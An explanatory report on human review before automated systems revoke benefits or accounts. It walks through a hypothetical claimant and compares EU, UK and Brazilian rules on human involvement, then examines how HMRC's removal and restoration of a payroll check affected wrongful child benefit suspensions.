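# Human review before revoking rights in automated decisions: where it helps and what it costs in privacy

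## What happens between a computer flag and a lost right?

Government agencies and companies use automated systems to check whether people still qualify for things they already have, such as a benefit, a licence, a visa record, a place on the voter roll or a work account. The system produces a flag when it finds a sign that someone may no longer qualify. The organisation may then revoke what the person has, meaning end, suspend or cut it. Human review before revocation means that a person examines the case after the flag and before any loss. Its main purpose is to prevent wrongful loss, which is the revocation of something that someone was still entitled to.

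Many of these systems contain no artificial intelligence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, counts systems that run on fixed rules or ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making. Someone can lose an income because of a comparison of two databases. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 people after flight records suggested that they had left the country; it eventually confirmed 38% as ineligible and 59% as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some agencies are now going beyond such matches. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed US state agencies that are experimenting with AI in benefits administration.

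### From a payroll record to an appeal

Irene Walsh, a hypothetical claimant, works part time in a bakery, rents a flat and receives a monthly housing allowance. In this example, only tenants who earn less than €1,500 a month qualify for the allowance.

The benefits agency has her application, which lists her name, date of birth, address and declared earnings. Her employer reports her pay to the tax authority each month, and the tax authority passes the payroll data to the agency. A program uses her name and date of birth to link her application to a payroll entry, then compares the pay in that entry with the limit. This is called a match, and its result is yes or no. Other agencies use a score. A formula or a trained model combines many details of a claim into one number, which estimates how likely the claim is to be wrong, and the agency looks at the claims above a cut-off.

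In March the payroll entry reads €2,100. The program flags it and adds Irene's name to a list. She has lost nothing yet. An official or a program must now decide whether to drop the flag, ask Irene for an explanation, suspend her allowance while the agency investigates, or end it. Suspension, unlike termination, keeps her claim open, but either way she doesn't have the allowance when her rent is due.

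Suppose the agency suspends Irene's payments. The April payment does not arrive, and a letter follows with the reason, a list of documents to send and a deadline. If the letter had gone out first, she would have had a notice period, meaning time to respond before the loss takes effect. She could then have looked for her payslips while she could still pay the rent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints investigator, examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which job seekers can lose income support for missed appointments and similar failures. Its report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), concluded that automatic suspension undermined people's ability to challenge penalties, and recommended that they ideally get five days to respond before a suspension.

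If Irene's documents do not satisfy the agency, it ends her allowance. She can appeal, typically to the agency itself and then to a tribunal or court, which may take months. If she wins, the agency restores the allowance and pays her the money she missed.

Back payments replace the lost money but don't undo the other damage, which is the main reason to treat revocation differently from the refusal of a new application. A refused applicant stays in the position she was in before. Irene, however, signed a lease counting on the allowance, and a missed month can mean a late fee, a loan or an eviction notice. In the Australian scheme, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out, people whose payments were cancelled went four weeks without income support and then had to reapply. By 1 December 2025, the authorities had repaid 604 people about A$1,445 each for one group of unlawful cancellations, the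 most recent of which was by then almost seventeen months old.

Revocation also differs in what the agency has to show. The agency has already found Irene entitled, so it needs a reason to think that something has changed, and at first the flag is its only reason. But if Irene does earn too much, public money is lost each month the agency waits, and she may later have to pay it back.

### Where a person can stand

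In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who must act before a decision can take effect, whom they compare to a gate, from a person who can merely step in, whom they compare to a switch. An official who has to approve each suspension is a gate, which is a human checkpoint in the strict sense. If the system will suspend Irene's allowance on Friday unless an official objects by Thursday, the official is a switch. When nobody acts, perhaps because the reviewer is ill or has 400 other files, the allowance continues with a gate but stops with a switch.

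An official who clicks "approve" on every file is formally part of the decision, but, as Baum and Laux note, that does not amount to oversight. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the information, time, competence and authority to change the result. Data protection law classifies a decision without such involvement as solely automated, which triggers legal duties.

The agency could have a person review Irene's case at four points. The first is after the computer flags her but before the agency acts on the flag. The EDPS regards review before an output takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind, because the harm has not yet happened. If an official drops the flag at this point, Irene avoids the letter, the search for payslips and the missed rent, and she may never learn that she was flagged. But the official works only from what the agency already holds.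 If the explanation for the €2,100 is in Irene's kitchen drawer, even a conscientious official can only suspect that it exists.

A notice period lets people supply that evidence if they receive the letter, understand it and can find the documents. It does little for someone who has moved house or is in hospital, and an agency may treat silence as grounds to stop paying. Notice is also not a checkpoint in itself, because the system can end Irene's allowance automatically when the deadline passes, without any official having to ask why she didn't respond.

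On appeal, someone new examines the case, including Irene's own account, and may have powers that front-line staff lack. An appeal can end a wrongful loss and repay it, but it prevents the loss only if payments continue in the meantime, and it helps only the people who appeal. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an early legal study of automated decisions by US agencies, Citron argued that poor notices discourage some people from seeking hearings and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. The abstract of a later presentation, *Technological Due Process* (2009), shows that the point about hearing officers is inferred from psychological research on deference to machines rather than from a count of hearing outcomes.

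The last check is an audit, in which officials re-examine a sample of finished cases. The EDPS points out that these decisions have already taken effect and that mistakes in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed. An audit this autumn would help next year's claimants more than it would help Irene. But it can expose patterns that no single file reveals, such as the program flagging half the bakery workers in town every March. Whether a review of many cases can prevent a loss depends more on its timing than its method. If the agency holds back a batch of suspensions until someone has reviewed it, then on Baum and Laux's account the reviewer can still change those decisions, and the check belongs with those that prevent a loss.

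### Three ways for a flag to be wrong

How much any of these positions helps depends on what went wrong, and Irene's €2,100 could be misleading for three quite different reasons.

The data may be wrong or incomplete. The payroll entry may belong to another Irene Walsh with the same date of birth, or the employer may have mistyped a figure. In the British child benefit case, the National Audit Office found that the flight data included people who had cancelled their trips and missed people who came home by ferry. To catch an error like this, a reviewer needs a second source for the same fact, such as a payslip or a call to the employer, because even a careful rereading of the flagged record won't show that an entry is wrong.

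The data may also be correct but the conclusion wrong. Suppose Irene earns €1,200 a month, but her employer underpaid her by €300 in each of the three previous months and paid the missing €900 in March, so she received €2,100 that month. If the rules assign late wages to the months when she earned them, she never passed the limit and is still entitled. A second data source would only confirm the €2,100. The reviewer needs to know the exceptions in the rules and facts about Irene that the payroll database may not record.

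The third possibility is that the rule is wrong. The program may apply an income limit that parliament raised last year, or one that no law ever contained. Citron reports that programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer, based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Although eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, it still produced hundreds of thousands of errors. Citron attributes this largely to misplaced trust in computers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because workers also entered fictitious data to get around the system's mistakes. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong but could not change the rule.

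The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes an Australian system in which an official reviewed a job seeker's case before a computer cancelled their payment. The official judged whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse for repeated failures to meet requirements. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. This complied with the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed the wording from the agency "must" impose the penalty to it "may". An official then also had to consider whether cancellation was right in the circumstances, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The agencies changed neither the system nor their procedures, and 964 people lost their payments unlawfully before the responsible department paused these cancellations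 in July 2024.

The agencies' quality checks did not find the fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered the checks at Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, unlikely to find it because the agency assumed that the automation followed the law. External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. More documents from the claimant would not have helped. To catch a bad rule, a reviewer must be able to compare the program's rule with the text of the law and have the authority to stop the program.

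Irene may not be able to tell which of the three has happened to her. The 2009 abstract of *Technological Due Process* says that people affected by automated decisions often cannot know whether a faulty algorithm, wrong facts or some combination produced the result. If her letter reads "income above limit", she has to guess whether to send a payslip, an explanation or a legal argument.

### How to tell whether a review works

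Reviewers make mistakes too. The best known is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags, so a fair measure has to cover both errors.

Suppose an agency raises 1,000 flags, of which 200 are wrong and 800 are correct. The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that a reviewer stops. The wrongful release rate is the share of correct flags that the reviewer dismisses. A careful reviewer who stops 160 of the wrong flags and dismisses 40 of the correct ones has a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful release rate of 5%. A reviewer who dismisses every fifth file without opening it will, on average, stop 40 of the wrong flags and dismiss 160 of the correct ones, so both rates are 20%.

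The override rate is the share of automated outputs that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. Each of these two reviewers changes 200 outputs in 1,000, so both have an override rate of 20%. An agency can calculate this rate from its own logs, but the rate does not distinguish the careful reviewer from the one who never opens a file. To calculate a catch rate, someone has to establish which flags were wrong, which requires finding out more about the people flagged.

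### The file that a review opens

More information about Irene would help a reviewer decide her case correctly. The official wants an identity number to rule out a mix-up with her namesake, and four months of payslips to see that the March payment included late wages. The official may also want the matching bank statements, which show where she shops, whom she sends money to and whether she pays a clinic. In the British child benefit enquiries, people were asked for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their family doctor. Someone has to collect, keep and read these papers.

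Human review reduces the privacy of everyone whose file is opened, including people it does not protect. In the example above, the careful reviewer opens 1,000 files to save 160 people from wrongly losing the benefit. The other 840 also give up some privacy, and most of them lose the benefit anyway.

Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect and use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, is therefore in tension with thorough review. The strength of that tension depends on the error. A mistaken identity or a misread payment may be impossible to sort out without Irene's papers, but an official can find an out-of-date income limit by comparing the program's rule with the law, without opening anybody's file.

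## When does the law require a person to decide?

Irene's housing agency may lawfully stop her allowance without an official reviewing her case, if national legislation permits this and contains suitable safeguards. The rule is stricter for a delivery platform that wants to suspend a courier's account, because an EU directive requires a human to make that decision. The table compares seven legal rules on human review, which differ in what triggers the duty, when a person must act and what that person must do. It leaves out the United States, where protection comes largely from court rulings on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

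| Rule | What triggers the duty | When a person must act | What the person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision; under the contract and consent exceptions, only on request | Have real influence on the result, or reconsider it | In force; the Commission has proposed new wording |
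| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract | Before the decision | Take the decision | Deadline passed on 2 December; four states met it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | While the system is in use | Watch over the system, with the power to override or stop it | Applies to benefits and employment from 2 December 2027 |
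| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A user's complaint about lost content or a closed account | After the loss | Supervise the decision on the complaint | In force |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | An automated decision to refuse or end a customer relationship | As part of the decision | Check that the decision is accurate and appropriate | Applies from July 2027 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, usually after the decision | Intervene in the case | In force |
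| Brazilian data protection law, Article 20 | A solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | Never | Nothing; a machine may carry out the review | In force |

### The general rule in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds both public agencies and companies. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A program that stops Irene's April payment makes such a decision. In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, gave the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. It also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if Irene never complains, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in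 2023.

Despite the ban, an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human intervention. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among them, although a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duties.

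Benefits agencies will usually rely on the exception for legislation, so their duties vary from country to country. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. German benefits law is looser and allows full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official. The unlawful Australian cancellations, which a computer kept making after Parliament had introduced discretion, show why discretion is a sensible place to draw the line.

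According to the Working Party, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program produces. If someone routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated, because the involvement is a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. That data may include Irene's bank statements, so meeting the legal test can affect her privacy.

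### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy their scores from someone else, which raises the question of who made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this question on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

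If the Court had accepted this, OQ would have had little protection from either company. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender, which did, could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan.

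The words "or end" extend the ruling to revocation. If a bank closes accounts because of a fraud score bought from a vendor, the vendor may be making decisions under Article 22, even though a bank employee signs each closure. The ruling does not specify how much reliance on a score is too much. A low override rate cannot settle this, since employees would rarely override the scores whether they trusted them blindly or checked them and found them accurate. A court would have to find out what the employees looked at and whether they could have decided otherwise.

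### The proposed rewording of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also widen the contract exception. Currently, a company will struggle to show that automation is necessary if it could reasonably have a person decide. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision.

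Member states soon resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, observed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed them. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Talks on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Until the institutions agree, the original Article 22 applies, and the Commission's version could still return in the negotiations.

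### A human being must close the account

The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10(5), a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision of "equivalent detriment". This duty applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision or the platform argues that the contract requires one. Self-employed couriers have the same protection as employees. Even a short suspension requires a human decision, which makes the person a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

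*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey that suggests why the timing matters. Nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and come from one US state, and they don't show how many of the others were rightly deactivated. But a worker who is cleared after three weeks still loses the income from that period.

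Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend the driver's account. That person could suspend it on little evidence and review the case properly the next day. This would probably satisfy the wording, but the first human decision would be little better than an automatic one.

The phrase "equivalent detriment" is also open to dispute. A platform can withhold work from a courier without suspending the account. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A courier who can log in but gets no shifts has lost about as much as one whose account is suspended, so there is a good argument that a person should have to make this decision too. The argument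 is weaker if the system removes only a few hours a week, and the directive sets no threshold.

The hardest question is what counts as taking a decision. Suppose a program recommends closing 300 accounts and an employee confirms all of them in one morning. A platform could argue that this is enough, because Article 10(5) mentions only "a human being". The European Parliament and Council attached their requirements of competence, training and authority to other people, namely the staff who oversee and evaluate the automated systems and the contact persons who explain decisions to workers. But an employee who cannot refuse, or never looks, has not taken a decision in any ordinary sense. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems also includes those that only support a decision, so the Parliament and Council evidently knew that a person may come between the program and the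 result. The better reading seems to be that confirmation without review or the power to refuse is not enough, which agrees with the Working Party's approach to Article 22. National legislators could remove the doubt by writing the competence requirement into the rule itself.

The platform must give the worker written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, so on a literal reading the deadline for correcting a mistake can pass before the deadline for replying to the worker. These rights to reasons and review do not extend to "business users", the term an older EU regulation uses for people who sell to consumers through a platform. Under that regulation, they generally receive 30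 days' notice, with reasons, before a platform ends its service to them altogether.

### Which states have complied

A directive takes effect through national law, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. The directive contains several separate reforms, so neither partial compliance nor an employment law guarantees that a person decides on suspensions.

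Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three states, not including Lithuania. Eight countries, among them Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said that his country would be late. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Court of Justice can fine states for late transposition, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

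Because of the delay, a courier in Berlin cannot yet win a case against a platform on Article 10(5) alone. Under the Court's case law, individuals cannot enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. German judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough. The GDPR is a regulation and applies without national legislation, so workers in countries that are late in transposing the directive can still rely on Article 22. Regulators have also been willing to act on automated dismissals. In August 2026, the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

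In states that have transposed the directive, data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data. They can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### AI systems, online accounts and bank customers

The AI Act applies to a narrower range of technology. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that inform the termination of employment. Irene's program is not on the list because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only execute human-written rules. If the agency used a trained model to score her claim, the Act would apply.

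Even then, the Act would not require an official to decide her case. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who monitors the whole system could satisfy these duties without reading individual claims. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, however, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

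Legislators have postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement became law in July 2026, but the proposed changes to the GDPR have not become law (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

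The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows automated suspension and requires human involvement only afterwards, if the user complains. A user who loses an account has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. Small companies are largely exempt. The rule suits platforms that handle very large numbers of posts, but someone who earns a living through a suspended account cannot use it while waiting for the platform's decision.

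Banks will face a rule closer to the Platform Work Directive. From 10 July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let them use automated systems to decide whether to take on or keep a customer only if meaningful human intervention ensures that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in cases involving a report of suspicious activity to the authorities. This exception makes the internal check more important, because a customer who may not be told of the suspicion cannot explain the transfer that caused it, and the bank's employee may be the only person able to notice a mistake.

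### A right to review in Britain and Brazil

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Ministers could use this power to raise the standard or to accept fairly minimal review.

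Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. A presidential decree removed the reference to a natural person before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the requirement in a softer form that would have let the regulator take account of a company's size and the volume of its data processing, but President Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. He said mandatory human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would interfere with credit scoring. Congress did not overturn the veto. Brazilians can still request a review and ask for the criteria behind a decision, but the company may use another program to do the review.

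A second program can help if it checks a different database, which may show that the €2,100 attributed to Irene belongs to someone with the same name. But if it applies the same rule to the same payroll entry, it will repeat the first result, and this will still count as the review the law entitles her to.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

In Europe, the Working Party's guidelines, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act all call for human reviewers to have competence and authority, and the directive and the Act also call for training. The directive protects oversight staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which matters if their employer dislikes them overriding the program. It also requires platforms to provide sufficient staff, which is the closest any of these rules comes to guaranteeing enough time for each case.

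These requirements all concern the people and resources that go into a review. None of the seven rules sets a minimum share of wrongful decisions that reviewers must catch, or requires an organisation to measure that share. The Platform Work Directive comes closest. It requires platforms to evaluate the impact of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and to change or abandon a system if they find that its decisions have infringed workers' rights. An organisation can therefore employ trained reviewers with full authority and comply with the law without knowing how many wrongful losses the reviewers prevent.

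### A human decision or a correct one

Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should require a person to decide at all. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq concluded that none of the usual justifications for such a right, including accuracy, participation and giving reasons, supports it in general. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argued for an individual right to challenge automated decisions, modelled on due process.

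On this view, Irene needs her April rent, and a program that correctly recognises late wages serves her better than an official who wrongly confirms the flag. A duty of human review also costs money and reduces privacy in every case, whereas under a right to contest, someone opens a file only when the affected person asks. The Court of Justice has made that right easier to use. In February 2025 it ruled in the case of a woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an operator's automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough.

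Defenders of a human decision can reply that the right to contest favours people who can use it, whereas an official who checks first protects Irene even if she does nothing. An official with discretion can also respond to circumstances that the rule-writers did not foresee, and must answer for the result. Some would add that it is degrading to lose one's livelihood without a human having considered the decision. Better accuracy would not meet that objection, nor would review by an official who approves 300 closures in a morning.

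Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many wrong flags reviewers stop. If they stop most of them, a human decision beforehand prevents losses that a later complaint can only repair. If they stop few, the money spent on review might do more good in better data and faster appeals.

A right to contest a revocation can also prevent a loss, provided that people can use it before the decision takes effect. EU law gives different protections to two groups of people who earn their living through platforms. A courier is entitled to a human decision, but may first hear of a complaint on the day the account closes, after an employee has already decided without hearing the courier's side. A business user generally has 30 days to respond before the service ends, but has no guarantee that a person will read the reply.

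## What happened when agencies removed or added a human check?

HMRC ran its child benefit scheme in three versions between 2024 and 2026. In the first, staff compared flagged cases with payroll records before stopping payments. HMRC dropped this check in the second version and restored it in the third. The National Audit Office analysed the first two versions using HMRC's unaudited data, and its counts allow a rough estimate of how many wrongful stoppages the check prevented.

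### The pilot

Child benefit is for people who live in the UK and are responsible for a child. Parents rarely have to confirm that they still qualify before the child turns 16, so HMRC can keep paying a family for years after it moves abroad. In 2024 HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records. The Home Office identified 4,262 people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them on simple grounds, for example because the claimant had died.

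Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They found signs of continuing work in the UK for 527 people, or 12% of the original matches, and did not suspend their payments. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments immediately. Of these, 1,411 turned out to be eligible.

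The payroll check stopped 527 of 1,938 wrong flags, a catch rate of about 27%. This assumes that all 527 people were eligible, which HMRC did not investigate. Some may have moved abroad while staying on a British payroll, so the wrongful release rate is unknown. The catch rate was low partly because PAYE does not cover self-employed people, so even an experienced official could not have used it to clear them.

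HMRC nevertheless took the pilot as support for suspending first. In the pilot, it had found 61% of the people it enquired about ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. Another reason, given in an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, was that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". That is plausible, since few parents ignore a missing payment. But a letter with a deadline might also have prompted many of the 1,411 to make contact, without stopping their money in the meantime.

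### The rollout without the payroll check

For the full rollout, HMRC had planned to use staff who had done similar work on tax credits, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, because a payment may be a pension, which a retired person can receive anywhere, and a company director can stay on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC considered the check too complicated for inexperienced staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, long after the suspension. Operational, analytical and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. Tomlinson (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process".

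HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August 2025 and more than 5,000 in the week of 20 October. Around mid-October it realised from the growing number of phone calls that something was wrong, yet it opened almost 10,000 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these people as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). A National Audit Office summary puts the number of eligible people suspended without warning at "over 8000". That number excludes 5,327 people who also lost their payments without warning but had them restored after HMRC looked at their payroll records.

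HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions and that staff had to suspend each payment manually, so the rollout had a human check before every loss. But staff were working from travel records with known gaps, and HMRC had removed the step that would have given them other information to compare the records with. People also lost their payments as soon as an enquiry started, although an HMRC director told MPs in January 2026 that travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry" (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

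### Why 38% and 54% are hard to compare

According to the National Audit Office, HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, but only 38% in the first rollout. The missing payroll check does not explain the difference, because both percentages count people cleared from payroll records among the matches investigated, whether HMRC cleared them before or after suspending their payments. Moving the check changed how many eligible people lost their payments, but not how many of the people flagged were eligible.

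A more likely cause is that the Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. With the longer period, a mother who spent the summer of 2021 abroad and came home by ferry could lose her payments in 2025. Some parents came under suspicion because of absences that ended before their child was born.

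Once the problems emerged, HMRC also let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. It considers this the main reason for the lower percentage. If so, some of the people it cleared may have been ineligible. The statistics can also count eligible people as ineligible, because HMRC ends the benefit of anyone who does not reply, including people who never received the letter. HMRC's count of ineligible people fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July, while it was reconsidering contested cases.

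The fault in the data was especially visible in Northern Ireland. Residents who flew out of a British airport and came home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland, or 90%, were eligible. The pilot probably included only about 140 cases from there, too few for HMRC to notice the pattern. But Northern Ireland accounted for only about 5% of the eligible people in the rollout, so it explains little of the gap between 38% and 54%.

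Figures from the first months are even less reliable. In January 2026 HMRC said it had restored payments to 71% of the people affected. It later found it had wrongly counted cases it never opened, according to a summary of its correspondence in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Eligible people also tend to reply quickly, while HMRC has to wait for ineligible people to miss their deadlines. In its revised data, the ineligible share of closed cases was 8% in December and 41% in February.

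### Notice, shorter forms and ferry records

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different process.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After suspension, in simplified form | Before the enquiry |
| Payments during the enquiry | Stop at once | Stop at once | Continue for at least a month |
| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
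| Initial form | 5 pages, 14 questions | Up to 14 pages and 73 questions | 6 pages, 15 questions |
| Ineligible | 54% of 4,183 matches | 38% of 23,794 matches | Almost half of the first 650 closed cases |

The most important change is that people now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and then another month before it makes a final decision. The delay costs public money when the person is ineligible, but four more weeks of child benefit for one child come to only about £108, which HMRC can try to recover.

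In the first rollout, HMRC sent its longest form to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It asked about their nationality, work, residence and partner to identify those who remained entitled under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. HMRC had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists. It now begins with the short form and sends the long one only to people whose answers suggest that the agreement may cover them. It has also stopped asking for letters from schools and doctors, and normally asks only for travel tickets and three months of bank statements.

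The ferry and tunnel records, by contrast, reduce privacy. They should prevent some wrong flags, but only because HMRC now uses more information about people's movements, including those of claimants nobody suspects. HMRC is also considering border entry records, data from other departments and credit reference data, but it has not yet found another source that reliably improves its assessments of where people live.

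Early results from the second rollout are encouraging but incomplete. By 27 July HMRC had closed about 650 of the almost 4,100 enquiries it had opened. Half of those closed so far found the claimant ineligible, and that share will rise if ineligible cases again take longer to close. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the government's forecast of £350 million over five years. HMRC hopes to make up some of the difference by looking further back for absences, this time with a safeguard against opening enquiries into trips made before the benefit began.

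### An experienced official or a second database?

The first rollout started without the pilot's payroll records or the officials who knew how to interpret them. HMRC later brought back the records but not the experienced officials, which gives some idea of how much each contributed. In late October 2025, it trained its new staff to do a simplified check for continuing employment in the UK. By mid-November, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments, 22% of the matches it had investigated. The experienced staff in the pilot had cleared 13%.

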